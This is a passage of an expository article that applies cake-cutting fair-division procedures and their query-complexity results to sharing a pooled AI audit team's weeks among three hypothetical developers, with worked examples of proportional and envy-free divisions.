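The United States has tried something close to a tradable entitlement. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease can receive a priority review voucher from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Congress later extended the vouchers to rare childhood diseases. A voucher entitles its holder to a priority review of another drug, which the FDA aims to finish in six months instead of the standard ten. The holder can sell the voucher, and in 2015 the drug company AbbVie bought one for $350 million. Because the FDA doesn't lower its standard of evidence for voucher drugs, AbbVie was paying for a review about four months faster.

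That price gives an idea of what developers of powerful AI models might pay for an early audit slot. The sale also shows the weakness of a market for places in the queue, because AbbVie's money went to the company that sold the voucher, not to the FDA's reviewers. A company that uses a voucher pays the agency an extra fee, but the agency needs time to find trained reviewers, and until they arrive, a faster review for one drug competes with other reviews for staff.

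The way companies earn vouchers is more promising. The operator of an audit pool could give first choice of weeks in the next round to developers that provide something the public needs, such as deep access for auditors or permission to publish unwelcome findings. This reward should not be transferable. If Cedar could sell Alder an early slot it had earned, both might be better off, but the richest developer could again buy the best weeks.

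## Running a proportional procedure

To give Alder, Birch and Cedar at least 40 points each, the operator has to ask them about their preferences. Cut-and-choose, last diminisher, the moving knife and Even-Paz are procedures that need only a few questions and are simple enough to run by email. All four guarantee an honest developer a fair share and give every developer one unbroken stretch of time.

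### The two questions an operator may ask

The Robertson-Webb model takes its name from Jack Robertson and William Webb, who described it in the 1990s. Woeginger and Sgall, in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*, gave it a precise form with two kinds of question. For the audit calendar they are:

- Eval(i, x): "How many points would our team's time from the start of the calendar to position x be worth to you?"
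- Cut(i, α): "If you had our team from the start, at what position would you reach α points?"

Birch values each of the first four weeks at 15 points and the fifth at 10, so its honest answer to Eval at position 5 is 4 × 15 + 10 = 70. Its honest answer to Cut for 40 points is 40 ÷ 15 = 2⅔.

In the strict form of the model, both questions are about a stretch of time that begins at the start of the calendar, and the operator may use Eval only at a position that some developer has already named. Edmonds and Pruhs, in *Cake Cutting Really is Not a Piece of Cake*, let the stretch start anywhere, which is more convenient once the operator has given out the first few weeks. The choice hardly affects how many questions a procedure needs, because a few strict questions can replace each flexible one, as Cseh and Fleiner (2018) show in *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares*.

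The model excludes other questions because, as Woeginger and Sgall point out, a claimant could otherwise encode all its preferences in the digits of a single number. A procedure could then ask each claimant only one question and seem far less demanding than it is. A real operator can ask any question. If a developer's points are constant within each week, 11 Eval questions reveal its whole table, since the total is known to be 120. But the table also reveals much about the developer's release plans, whereas in a last-diminisher round Alder may have to disclose only one date.

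### Cut-and-choose for two developers

Suppose only Alder and Cedar want the team, so a fair share is 60 points. The operator asks Alder where it would reach 60 points, and Alder answers position 3. The operator then asks Cedar what the time up to position 3 is worth. Cedar answers 30, so it prefers the rest of the calendar, 3–12, which it values at 90. Cedar gets 3–12, and Alder gets 0–3, which it values at 60.

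Alder is safe whichever part it gets, because it cut the calendar into two parts that it values equally. Cedar is safe because it values the two parts at 120 in total, so at least one must be worth 60 or more to it. Each developer is safe even if the other is dishonest.

The roles are unequal, however. An honest cutter gets exactly half, while the chooser often gets more. If Cedar cuts instead, it cuts at 6, Alder takes 0–6 for 90 points and Cedar is left with 60. The operator should therefore toss a coin for the roles. (A cutter that knows the other's preferences can also gain by cutting dishonestly.)

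### Last diminisher

Banach and Knaster found the oldest solution for three or more claimants, which Steinhaus published in 1948. One claimant marks off a piece at the left end of the cake that it values at exactly 1/n of the total. Each of the others in turn trims the piece to exactly 1/n if it thinks the piece is worth more, and otherwise passes. The last claimant to trim the piece, or the one who marked it if nobody trims, takes it and leaves. The trimmings go back to the rest of the cake, which the remaining claimants divide in the same way.

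Trimming only moves the right-hand edge to the left, so the operator can skip the turns, ask every developer for its own mark, and give the piece to the developer whose mark is furthest left.

The winner has 1/n of the total by its own measure. Each loser's mark lies no earlier than the winner's, so the piece that has gone is worth at most 1/n to each loser, and what remains is worth at least (n − 1)/n. The same reasoning applies in every round. When k claimants remain, with R for the part of the cake not yet given out:

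Vᵢ(R) ≥ (k/n) · Vᵢ(C), for every remaining claimant i

Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026) call this the abundance condition in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*. When k is 1, the condition means that the last claimant's remainder is worth at least 1/n of the total. Each claimant's condition follows from its own marks, so an honest developer would get its share even if all the others conspired against it.

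The operator asks n developers for a mark in the first round, n − 1 in the next, and so on down to two:

n + (n − 1) + … + 2 = n(n + 1)/2 − 1

That is five questions for three developers and 35 for eight. For large n, the number grows in proportion to n².

### The moving knife

In 1961 Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier replaced the turns with a knife that moves slowly across the cake from left to right. The first claimant to value the part behind the knife at 1/n of the total calls "stop" and takes that part. The knife then continues from there for the remaining claimants. An audit operator could run this procedure on a conference call by reading out dates.

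A knife that moves continuously doesn't fit the Robertson-Webb model, because it in effect puts a question to everyone at every instant. But if the developers are honest, the operator gets the same result by asking for their marks and taking the earliest. On the 12-week calendar it goes as follows:

1. Starting from 0, Alder reaches 40 points at 2, Birch at 2⅔ and Cedar at 4. Alder stops the knife and takes 0–2.
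2. Starting from 2, Birch has two weeks at 15 points and needs one more at 10, so it reaches 40 at 5. Cedar would reach 40 at 6. Birch takes 2–5.
3. Cedar takes the rest, 5–12, which it values at 70.

Everyone has at least 40 points, so the division is proportional, but it isn't envy-free. Alder values Birch's stretch at 2 × 20 + 5 = 45, more than its own 40. Birch values Cedar's at 3 × 10 + 4 × 5 = 50, more than its own 40. Envy arises because a developer that has taken its piece has no say in how the others divide the rest. Alder's mark ensures that the remainder is worth 80 points to it, but the others may split that remainder into pieces that Alder values unequally.

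All the surplus has gone to Cedar, the last to call, partly because of the direction in which the operator read the dates. Suppose the operator instead reads backwards from the end of week 12. Cedar is now the first to reach 40 points, at position 8, and takes 8–12. Birch is next and takes 4–8, also for 40. Alder gets 0–4, which it values at 80. Alder's points have risen from 40 to 80 and Cedar's have fallen from 70 to 40, although nobody's preferences have changed. An operator that chose the direction after learning the developers' preferences could favour whichever developer it liked, so it should announce the direction beforehand or draw lots for it.

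The operator can also share the surplus more evenly by collecting all the marks on a single form. Each developer states where it would reach 40 and 80 points, counting from the start of the calendar. Alder writes 2 and 4, Birch 2⅔ and 6, and Cedar 4 and 8. Alder has the earliest 40-point mark, so it gets 0–2. Of the other two, Birch has the earlier 80-point mark, so it gets 2–6, and Cedar gets 6–12. Birch now has 50 points and Cedar 60.

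The form gives the same guarantee as the moving-knife procedure. Birch's stretch starts at or before its own 40-point mark and ends at its 80-point mark, so it is worth at least 40 points to Birch. Cedar's 80-point mark is no earlier than Birch's, so the remaining stretch is worth at least 40 points to Cedar.

### Even-Paz

In 1984, Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a faster method than removing one claimant at a time. The operator splits the claimants into two groups, gives each group part of the calendar, and repeats the process within each group until each claimant has its own part.

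With an even number of claimants, each marks the point that divides the calendar into two parts it values equally. The operator sorts the marks by date and cuts the calendar at the last mark in the first half of the list. The claimants whose marks are in that half share the earlier part of the calendar, and the others share the later part. With an odd number, the claimants mark a split as close to half as the number of claimants allows, so three claimants each mark the point where the earlier part holds one third of the calendar's value to them.

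Each claimant in the left group has its mark at or before the cut, so it values the left part at half of the total or more, and half of the claimants will share that part. Likewise, each claimant in the right group has its mark at or after the cut, so it values the right part at half or more. If the number of claimants is odd, each claimant still values its group's part at a fraction of the total at least as large as the group's fraction of the claimants. The abundance condition therefore still holds after every split, and a claimant who ends up alone has at least 1/n of the total by its own valuation.

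As before, the three developers first mark one third of the total, at 2, 2⅔ and 4, and Alder gets 0–2. Birch and Cedar then each mark the point that halves the value of what remains. Birch values 2–12 at 90 and reaches 45 at 5.5, while Cedar values it at 100 and reaches 50 at 7. The operator cuts at 5.5, so Birch gets 45 points and Cedar gets 65. Any cut between 5.5 and 7 would also keep the guarantee.

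| Procedure | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving knife from week 1 | 0–2 (40) | 2–5 (40) | 5–12 (70) |
| Moving knife from week 12 | 0–4 (80) | 4–8 (40) | 8–12 (40) |
| Single form | 0–2 (40) | 2–6 (50) | 6–12 (60) |
| Even-Paz | 0–2 (40) | 2–5.5 (45) | 5.5–12 (65) |

All four divisions leave someone envious. Alder envies Birch in three of them, and when the knife starts from week 12, Birch envies Alder.

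Even-Paz needs five marks for the three developers in the example, the same as last diminisher, but fewer in larger pools. If n is a power of two, every developer makes one mark at each of log₂ n levels, for a total of n log₂ n. Eight developers make 24 marks instead of 35, and 64 developers make 384 instead of 2,079.

### Why no procedure can be much faster

Woeginger and Sgall prove that, in the worst case, the number of questions must grow at least as fast as n log n, the same rate as in Even-Paz. The proof covers procedures that make no random choices and give each claimant a single stretch, and it counts both Eval and Cut questions. It uses cakes on which each claimant's value lies in a few tiny spots, placed so that only one left-to-right order of the claimants allows a fair division. The operator has to find that order among the n! possible orders.

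*An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* (Arndt, Pruhs and Tran, 2026) uses the same cakes to extend the result to procedures that make random choices. It shows that the operator learns from each answer only whether a claimant belongs before, at or after a certain place in the order. With three possible outcomes per question, the operator needs about log₃(n!) questions on average, which grows like n log n. For eight developers there are 40,320 possible orders, and the formula gives about ten questions. Even-Paz needs 24, but its count also grows like n log n.

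Edmonds and Pruhs drop the assumption that each claimant receives a single stretch. Pieces can't overlap, so at least half of the claimants must get pieces no wider than 2/n of the cake. A piece that narrow must be unusually valuable to its owner for its width, and finding one takes on the order of log n questions. At least half the claimants need such a piece, so the total is again on the order of n log n. The result holds even if the procedure guarantees only a fixed fraction of the fair share.

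This proof doesn't cover procedures that make random choices, because a random guess finds a narrow, rich piece at least half of the time. But Edmonds and Pruhs show that the bound does cover random procedures when claimants can answer a Cut question only to within a fixed percentage. Developers are closer to this case, since they can hardly know to the hour when they will have had 40 points' worth of auditing.

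The result is different if only Cut questions count. Even and Paz conjectured that no procedure without random choices could work with a number of Cut questions proportional to n. Four decades later, in 2026, Arndt, Im and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a procedure that uses order n Cut questions and order n² Eval questions. In August 2026 Nisarg Shah announced a procedure, developed with the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol, that reduces the number of Eval questions to order n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

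The number of questions should not be a problem for the operator of a small pool, since 35 emails are manageable, but waiting for the replies is more of one. With eight developers, last diminisher takes seven rounds and Even-Paz takes three, and each round must finish before the next can start. If developers need two working days to reply, that is 14 working days against six. The single form takes one round, although the eight developers would have to supply 56 marks in total. The form is therefore the best of the four choices for audit time, unless developers object to disclosing the extra dates. The number of questions matters more if the operator also wants to remove envy. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) gives a protocol for this that needs on the order of n⁶ log n questions.

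### Unequal entitlements

Suppose the operator has decided that Alder is entitled to half of the total value and Birch and Cedar to a quarter each. It can write the shares as 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4 and run any of the procedures with four claimants, two of whom are copies of Alder. This is cloning. Each of the four is due a quarter of 120, or 30 points, and the moving knife works as follows:

1. From 0, an Alder clone reaches 30 points at 1.5, Birch at 2 and Cedar at 3. The clone takes 0–1.5.
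2. From 1.5, the other Alder clone reaches 30 at 3, Birch at 3.5 and Cedar at 4.5. The clone takes 1.5–3.
3. From 3, Birch reaches 30 at 5.5 and Cedar at 6. Birch takes 3–5.5.
4. Cedar takes the rest, 5.5–12, worth 65.

Alder gets the stretch 0–3, which it values at 60. Its clones happened to get neighbouring stretches, but if preferences had been different, a rival's stretch could have fallen between them, and Alder would have had to host the team twice.

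Cloning becomes clumsy when the shares are not simple fractions. If a risk score produced entitlements of 37%, 33% and 30%, the operator would have 100 claimants, and Even-Paz would require 672 marks, many of them duplicates. In general, cloning takes on the order of D log D questions, where D is the common denominator of the shares.

Cseh and Fleiner's method avoids this by treating each developer as a single participant for as long as possible. Every developer marks the point that splits the calendar as nearly as possible in half. The operator adds up the developers' entitlements in the order of their marks, from left to right, and cuts at the mark where the sum first reaches half the total. Developers with earlier marks share the left part and those with later marks share the right. The developer whose mark became the cut joins the left group, and also the right group if part of its entitlement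 remains. The operator then repeats the process in each part.

With shares of 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, Alder marks 3, Birch 4 and Cedar 6. Alder's entitlement alone reaches half, so the operator cuts at 3 and gives Alder 0–3. Birch and Cedar then halve the remainder as in Even-Paz. Birch marks 6.25 and Cedar marks 7.5, so Birch gets 3–6.25, which it values at 37.5 points, and Cedar gets 6.25–12, which it values at 57.5. The division takes five marks in total.

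The method never needs more than 2(n − 1)⌈log₂ D⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is eight for these shares, and 28 for the percentages that would have needed 672 marks. Cseh and Fleiner also prove that every procedure without random choices needs on the order of n log D questions in the worst case, so no such procedure can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. The method also suits an operator that depends on goodwill, because all developers in a group answer the same question and none has to cut while a rival chooses.

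### When the number of weeks is fixed

All these procedures ignore length, so when the knife starts from week 1, Alder gets two weeks of auditing and Cedar gets seven. If the operator fixes each developer's number of weeks first, a proportional division is much harder to find by asking questions. *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting* proves that no finite number of Eval and Cut questions is always enough to find a proportional division into equal lengths, even for two claimants with identical preferences. On the order of n²/ε questions are enough if each claimant accepts falling short of its fair share by a fraction ε of the total value. Such a division may need up to 2n − 2 cuts, or four for three developers.

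A different kind of question avoids the difficulty. Suppose Alder and Birch share the calendar and each must get six weeks. The operator slides a six-week window along it, starting at 0–6, which Alder values at 90 and Birch at 80. At 6–12, the window would cover exactly the weeks it left out at the start, so each developer's value for it must pass through 60, half the calendar's value, on the way. Alder's reaches 60 first, at 2–8, and the operator stops there. Alder is now indifferent between the window and the other six weeks. Birch values the window at 70 and takes it, while Alder gets 0–2 and 8–12, which it values at 60. Alder has to host the team twice, but both developers get six weeks and at least half of the value.

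If the developers have handed over complete tables of points, the operator needs no windows and can calculate such a division directly.

### Checking the answers and the pieces

A developer's answers can contradict one another. Suppose Birch says that the time up to position 3 is worth 45 points and later gives 3.5 as the position where the value reaches 40. The half-week in between would be worth −5 points, which is impossible if more audit time is never worse. The operator can catch such errors by listing each developer's answers in order of position and checking that the points never fall.

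As long as some table of points fits all of a developer's answers, the procedure can continue unchanged. The developer will get a fair share according to that table, and Woeginger and Sgall say that if its real preferences are different, it lied and has no right to complain. When no table fits, they have the operator replace the developer's answer with one that is consistent with its earlier answers. The other developers lose nothing, because their guarantees depend on their own answers.

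An audit operator should first ask the developer for a correction, before the developer has seen anyone else's marks, since a mistyped date is more likely than deliberate manipulation. If no correction comes, the operator can spread the points evenly between the positions that the developer has already valued. Birch's 45 points for three weeks would become 15 a week, which puts its 40-point mark at 2⅔ weeks. Passing this check doesn't show that a developer is honest, because a dishonest developer can keep its answers consistent.

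Weeks that a developer values at zero cause a different problem. Suppose Cedar gives 10 points to each of the first four weeks and 0 to weeks 5 and 6, when it can't host anyone. Its total reaches 40 points at position 4 and is still 40 at position 6, so any position from 4 to 6 is a correct answer. Woeginger and Sgall's convention is to take the earliest, which is sensible here because it leaves weeks 5 and 6 for a developer that can use them.

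The operator must also check each piece's length, because Alder's two weeks may be too short for an audit to find anything. Suppose the operator sets a minimum stay of three weeks and lets nobody stop the knife sooner. Alder and Birch are both ready to stop it at 3. If Alder wins the tie, it gets 0–3 for 60 points, Birch gets 3–6.5 for 40, and Cedar gets 6.5–12 for 55.

That works for these three developers, but with the minimum in place, the procedure no longer guarantees everyone a proportional share. Birch values Alder's three weeks at 45 points, which leaves only 75 for Birch and Cedar to divide. If Cedar had the same preferences as Birch, at least one of them would have got 37.5 points or fewer.

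A safer way is to count any stretch shorter than three weeks as worth nothing and promise each developer its maximin share (the value it places on the worst stretch in its own best three-way cut). Elkind and colleagues' method for changeovers can also deliver this guarantee. Cedar's guarantee stays at 40 points, and Birch's falls to 37.5. Alder's falls to 30, because its first stretch has to include weeks 1–3, which leaves only 60 points for the other two. The operator should publish these guarantees along with the minimum stay, so that no developer wrongly expects 40 points.

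## Running an envy-free procedure

At least one developer preferred another's weeks under each of the four proportional divisions. An operator can remove this envy with an envy-free procedure, but such procedures take more questions and rounds of email and often split a developer's time into several visits.

### When envy-freeness is worth the cost

A developer can envy another's allotment only if it knows what the other received. Contracts today are separate and mostly unpublished, so a developer with a fair share has little to compare it with, and a proportional procedure is good enough. A pool makes comparison easier, because the operator may publish the calendar, or the developers may run the pool together and learn each other's weeks. Secrecy might not last in any case, because evaluators' published reports reveal roughly when they did the work.

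Envy can be large even when everyone has a fair share. *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026) gives an example in which Alice values her own piece of a cake at 7/18 of the total, Bob's at 1/18 and Carol's at 10/18. On a calendar worth 120 points, Alice would value her own time at 46.7 points, which is more than her fair share of 40, but she would value Carol's at 66.7. A developer in Alice's position might well leave a voluntary scheme. The operator should therefore accept the extra burden of an envy-free procedure when developers can see each other's allotments and are free to leave.

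Unequal entitlements need a different test. If Alder is entitled to twice as much as Birch, Birch has no complaint merely because it would prefer Alder's time. The fair comparison divides each piece by its owner's weight:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ Vᵢ(Aⱼ)/wⱼ, for every i and j

Cloning achieves this, because an envy-free division among two copies of Alder and one each of Birch and Cedar satisfies the condition for weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But the operator then needs a procedure for four claimants, which takes far more work than one for three.

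### Selfridge-Conway for three developers

John Selfridge found the standard procedure for three claimants around 1960, and John Conway later found it independently. It needs at most five cuts, and Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2015), in *Waste Makes Haste*, count 13 questions. One developer cuts, another trims and the third chooses first. Suppose the operator draws lots and Cedar is to cut, Birch to trim and Alder to choose:

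1. Cedar cuts the calendar into three stretches that it values equally: 0–4, 4–8 and 8–12, worth 40 points each.
2. Birch values these at 60, 40 and 20. It trims its favourite until it ties with its second choice, which leaves 0–2⅔, worth 40. The operator sets the trimming, 2⅔–4, aside.
3. Alder chooses first and takes 0–2⅔, which it values at 53.3.
4. Birch chooses next. It would have had to take the trimmed stretch if Alder had left it, but Alder has taken it, so Birch takes 4–8 for 40.
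5. Cedar gets 8–12, also for 40.

Nobody is envious so far. Alder chose first. Birch had made two stretches tie for best, and Alder could take only one, so the other was left for Birch. Cedar cut the stretches to be equal in its own view and has an untrimmed one, and trimming can only have made another stretch worse.

The trimming still has to be divided. Whichever of Alder and Birch did not take the trimmed stretch cuts the trimming into three parts that it values equally. In this case Birch cuts, and each part is 4/9 of a week long and worth 6.7 points to it. Alder chooses a part first, then Cedar, and Birch gets the last one.

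Alder again chooses first and Birch values all three parts equally, so neither envies another developer's part. Cedar chooses before Birch, so it cannot envy Birch's part. Cedar chooses after Alder but does not envy Alder's total share, because even with the entire trimming Alder would have only the original stretch 0–4, which Cedar values at 40, the same as its own stretch 8–12.

The table shows how many points each developer assigns to each final allotment. In every row, the developer's own allotment is worth at least as much as any other.

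| Valued by | Alder's time | Birch's time | Cedar's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 62.2 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Birch | 46.7 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Cedar | 31.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

Aziz and Mackenzie (2016) point out in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents* that an honest claimant in an envy-free procedure will not envy the others, even if they misreport.

The roles affect how much each developer gets. If Alder cuts, Birch trims (again keeping the earlier part) and Cedar chooses first, Alder ends up with 50 points, Birch with 40 and Cedar with 50. The operator should therefore assign the roles by lot. It should also allow time for six replies in sequence, which take 12 working days if each reply takes two, whereas the single form for a proportional division needs only one round.

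### Fragments of two days

Each part of the trimming is about two working days long. In the worst case, the team would go from Alder to Birch to Cedar and then through all three again, with five changeovers in 12 weeks. Because each developer values the three parts equally, the operator can reduce the changeovers by giving Alder the part next to Alder's stretch and Birch the part next to Birch's. Alder then has 0–3.11 and Birch has 3.56–8, both unbroken.

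Cedar still gets two days in week 4 and nothing more until week 9. Two days are too short for an audit, and the extra changeover would use up some of that time. If the two days are worthless to Cedar, its share is worth 40 points to it, while it values Birch's unbroken stretch at 44.4, so it envies Birch again. The second phase was meant to prevent this, but the proof assumes that any part of a week is worth a proportionate share of the whole week.

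### More than three developers

The first phase extends easily to four claimants. The first claimant cuts five equal pieces, the second trims up to two of them so that three tie for best, and the third trims one so that two tie. They then choose in reverse order, starting with the fourth claimant, who has neither cut nor trimmed. Nobody envies anyone, but the trimmings are left over. Repeating the phase on them leaves smaller trimmings, and some may remain after any number of rounds.

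To finish, a procedure needs some claimants to stop caring about the leftovers. Write R for the time not yet given out. Claimant i dominates claimant j if its advantage over j is at least as large as the value it places on everything that is left:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) − Vᵢ(Aⱼ) ≥ Vᵢ(R)

Claimant i dominates claimant j if i would not envy j even if j received all of R. After the first phase of the example, Cedar dominates Alder because Cedar's advantage is 40 − 26.7 = 13.3 points, and the trimming is worth the same 13.3 points to Cedar. Once everyone outside a group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders can keep what they have and leave, and the group divides the rest among its members.

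Steven Brams and Alan Taylor used this idea in 1995 in the first envy-free procedure for any number of claimants. It always finishes, but even with four claimants the number of questions can be arbitrarily large, depending on their preferences. A claimant may prefer its own piece by only a tiny margin, and it cannot dominate anyone until the leftovers shrink below that margin. In the dividing step that later procedures use, each round with four claimants at least halves the leftovers' value to the cutter. If the margin is a millionth of the leftovers, 20 rounds are enough, and if it is a billionth, 30 are. Because the margin can be even smaller, repetition alone gives no fixed limit.

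Aziz and Mackenzie (2015), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents*, get around this by having claimants swap pieces they already hold. They first demonstrate the method with three claimants. Suppose Cedar cuts and Alder takes the trimmed piece, so Cedar dominates Alder. The operator then repeats the phase on the trimming. If Birch takes the trimmed piece this time, Cedar dominates both and can leave. If Alder takes it again, Alder and Birch swap their pieces from one of the two rounds. Alder received a little more than it needed in each round, so its surplus from one round covers its loss from swapping in the other. Cedar now dominates both, and Alder and Birch divide what is left by cut-and-choose.

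For four claimants, the procedure needs at most 203 cuts and, by Segal-Halevi and colleagues' count, 584 questions. An operator could send that many questions, but 203 cuts would divide 12 forty-hour weeks into 204 pieces averaging about two hours and twenty minutes each.

Aziz and Mackenzie extended the result to any number of claimants in 2016, with a limit of six n's stacked as exponents:

n^(n^(n^(n^(n^n))))

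Even for two claimants, who need only cut-and-choose, this upper limit has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Actual runs might be much shorter, but nobody could use the limit to schedule audits.

### How the gap closed in 2026

In 2009 Ariel Procaccia proved that every envy-free procedure needs at least on the order of n² questions in the worst case. This made envy-freeness harder than proportionality, for which on the order of n log n questions are enough. The gap between the n² lower limit and the upper limit, a tower of exponents, was enormous, and it remained so after Sokolov lowered the upper limit to roughly n to the power 8n² in 2023.

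It closed within about three months. In September 2026, *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) lowered the limit to 2ⁿ times a power of n. The 2016 procedure generates a huge stock of partial divisions so that swaps made for one pair of claimants don't interfere with swaps for another. Ye and Bai showed that a much smaller stock is enough if the procedure first discards the partial divisions that too few others could replace. In October, *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) gave a procedure with a somewhat higher limit but a short, elementary proof.

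Trimming caused most of the remaining exponential growth in the number of questions. Earlier procedures searched through possible orders of claimants and pieces to decide who should receive each trimmed piece. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) replaces this search with random trials and checks each result exactly before accepting it. The expected number of questions grows roughly like n³⁰, where n is the number of claimants. This is polynomial, but for eight claimants 8³⁰ is about 10²⁷.

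Aziz removed the randomness in November and reduced the order to n⁶ log n. His procedure uses a shared table of answers to estimate what each claimant would receive under each of the n! possible assignments. It then takes the median estimates. If these are wrong, a test identifies a claimant whose value they understate, which rules out at least half of the remaining assignments. For eight claimants, about 16 such tests are enough.

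On 2 December, *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) showed that an envy-free procedure that makes no random choices needs on the order of n³ questions, with matching upper and lower limits. Eleven researchers, including Aziz and Procaccia, contributed the result, and Gasarch reports that they used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The upper limit comes from permanently settling each of the n² comparisons between a claimant and a piece, using about n questions on average. The lower limit holds even when everyone's preferences are almost uniform across the cake, so an operator can't count on similar developers being easy to satisfy.

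For eight developers, n³ is 512, although the actual number of questions also depends on a constant that the order of growth leaves out. That many questions might be manageable if a computer answered for each developer. Fragmentation is the bigger obstacle, because all these procedures may give a claimant many separate pieces, and none of the improvements guarantees an audit operator a small number of visits.

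### One unbroken stretch each

An envy-free division that gives each claimant a single stretch of time always exists, however many claimants there are. But Stromquist (2008), in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols*, proved that for three or more claimants, no finite procedure can always find such a division by asking them questions. The result covers even procedures that, like Brams and Taylor's, have no fixed limit on their length.

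His proof uses preferences for which only one pair of cuts works. Suppose there are two dates that split the calendar into three stretches, which three developers value as follows:

| | First stretch | Middle stretch | Last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Another | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| A third | 45 | 30 | 45 |

Each developer can have a stretch worth 45 points to it, so cutting at these dates leaves no envy. If the operator makes the middle stretch longer at both ends, two developers insist on it, and if it makes the middle stretch shorter, nobody will take it. If it moves both cuts in the same direction, either nobody accepts one of the outer stretches or two developers insist on the same one. (This last step requires that no developer values any moment at twice as much as another moment or more.)

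The operator therefore has to find both dates exactly. Stromquist compares this to guessing an arbitrary real number when the only replies are "too high" and "too low". At every stage, some other set of preferences fits all the developers' answers so far but puts the correct cuts at dates that nobody has yet named.

The theorem applies only to procedures that learn about preferences one answer at a time, so it need not stop an audit operator. If developers submit complete tables, with points spread evenly within each week, the operator can calculate an exact envy-free division. Every no-envy condition is a linear inequality once the order of the developers and the weeks containing the two cuts are fixed. Three developers and 12 weeks give 6 orders and 78 pairs of weeks, so there are 468 small sets of inequalities, at least one of which must have a solution.

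There are many solutions for Alder, Birch and Cedar. One gives Alder weeks 0–3, Birch weeks 3–7 and Cedar weeks 7–12, worth 60, 45 and 50 points to them respectively. Birch also values Alder's three weeks at exactly 45, so it doesn't envy Alder. The team changes companies only twice. Compared with Selfridge-Conway, Alder and Birch lose about two points each, Cedar gains more than five, and there are no two-day visits. However, the developers have to disclose their tables.

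### Accepting a little envy

An operator that doesn't have the tables can aim for a division that is nearly envy-free. With ε for the tolerated envy as a fraction of the total value, the condition is:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Aⱼ) − ε · Vᵢ(C), for every i and j

If ε is 1%, a developer may value another's audit time up to 1.2 points more than its own. For Cedar, 1.2 points is equivalent to a little over half a working day. The developers' estimates are too rough to justify insisting on exact envy-freeness.

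A method that Francis Su published in 1999 and credited to Forest Simmons shows why approximation helps. The operator lists every way of cutting the calendar into three stretches at the ends of working days, and arranges these divisions in a triangular grid where neighbours differ by a day. The operator labels each division with one developer's name, so that every small triangle of neighbours carries all three names, and asks that developer which stretch it would choose. As long as nobody chooses an empty stretch, a theorem called Sperner's lemma guarantees that in some small triangle the three developers choose three different stretches. The divisions in that triangle are almost the same, so the operator can pick any one and give each developer the stretch it chose. Any remaining envy is worth at most about three working days. A finer grid reduces it, but only an infinite series of grids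 is sure to eliminate it.

Asking about every point on the grid would be wasteful. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, work out how fast the number of questions must grow as the tolerance ε shrinks. For three or four claimants, it grows like log(1/ε), so halving the tolerance adds a fixed number of questions. For five, it grows no faster than the square of that logarithm. For seven or more, it grows at least as fast as the cube root of 1/ε, so a tolerance a thousand times smaller can require at least ten times as many questions. The case of six is still open.

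The jump occurs because seven claimants have enough conflicting preferences to encode a long hidden path. Any nearly envy-free division reveals where the path ends, but each answer reveals only a few steps. Mackenzie and Suzuki also give strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists in general for seven or more claimants, even with complete tables of their preferences.

These results concern very fine tolerances, but an audit calendar is coarse. Twelve weeks have 60 working days, which can be cut into seven stretches of whole days in about 45 million ways. A computer can check all of them and pick the one with the least envy. A more basic problem is that seven developers would get less than two weeks each on average, which is too short for many audits.

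### Leaving some time unallocated

The operator can also avoid envy by leaving some of the time unallocated. In the example, it could stop Selfridge-Conway after the first phase. Alder would get 0–2⅔, Birch 4–8 and Cedar 8–12, all unbroken blocks, worth 53.3, 40 and 40 points respectively, and the trimming would be left over. All three developers happen to reach their fair share here, but the first phase guarantees each only a quarter of the total, or 30 points, because it produces four pieces and a claimant's favourite of the four must be worth at least a quarter.

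Segal-Halevi and colleagues show that if each claimant gets one piece and a cutter chosen in advance starts with three equal pieces, no method can guarantee each claimant more than a quarter, because the other two might both value those pieces at a half, a quarter and a quarter. They raise the guarantee to a third by choosing the cutter after seeing the claimants' marks, which takes at most three cuts and 54 questions.

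If the operator has used the single form for a proportional division, it already has the marks it needs. Each of Birch's marks, 2⅔ and 6, lies between Alder's and Cedar's corresponding marks, so the operator cuts there and asks Alder and Cedar which stretch they prefer. Alder prefers 0–2⅔, which it values at 53.3 points, and Cedar prefers 6–12, which it values at 60. Birch values the three stretches at 40 points each and takes the remaining one, 2⅔–6.

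Nobody envies anyone, and no time is left over. If Alder and Cedar had both wanted the middle stretch, one of them would have trimmed it until it valued the stretch the same as its second choice, and the trimmed-off time would have stayed unallocated. Other orders of the marks need a different cutter or trimmer, but Segal-Halevi and colleagues check every order and find that at least one choice works for each.

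This procedure is better than Selfridge-Conway for three developers who don't want to disclose their tables. It needs one form and a few follow-up questions, and every developer gets a single visit. However, Birch gets fewer than the 50 points it would have had if the operator had used the same form for a merely proportional division.

The method works less well with more developers. With four, each is guaranteed an unbroken stretch worth only a seventh of the total, or about 17 points when a fair share is 30. Four developers can each be guaranteed a full quarter if they accept separate pieces, but this may take 24 cuts. Aziz and Mackenzie can guarantee each of n claimants an unbroken piece worth 1/(3n) of the total, a third of a fair share, using at most n³(n²)ⁿ questions, or about 4.2 million for four developers.

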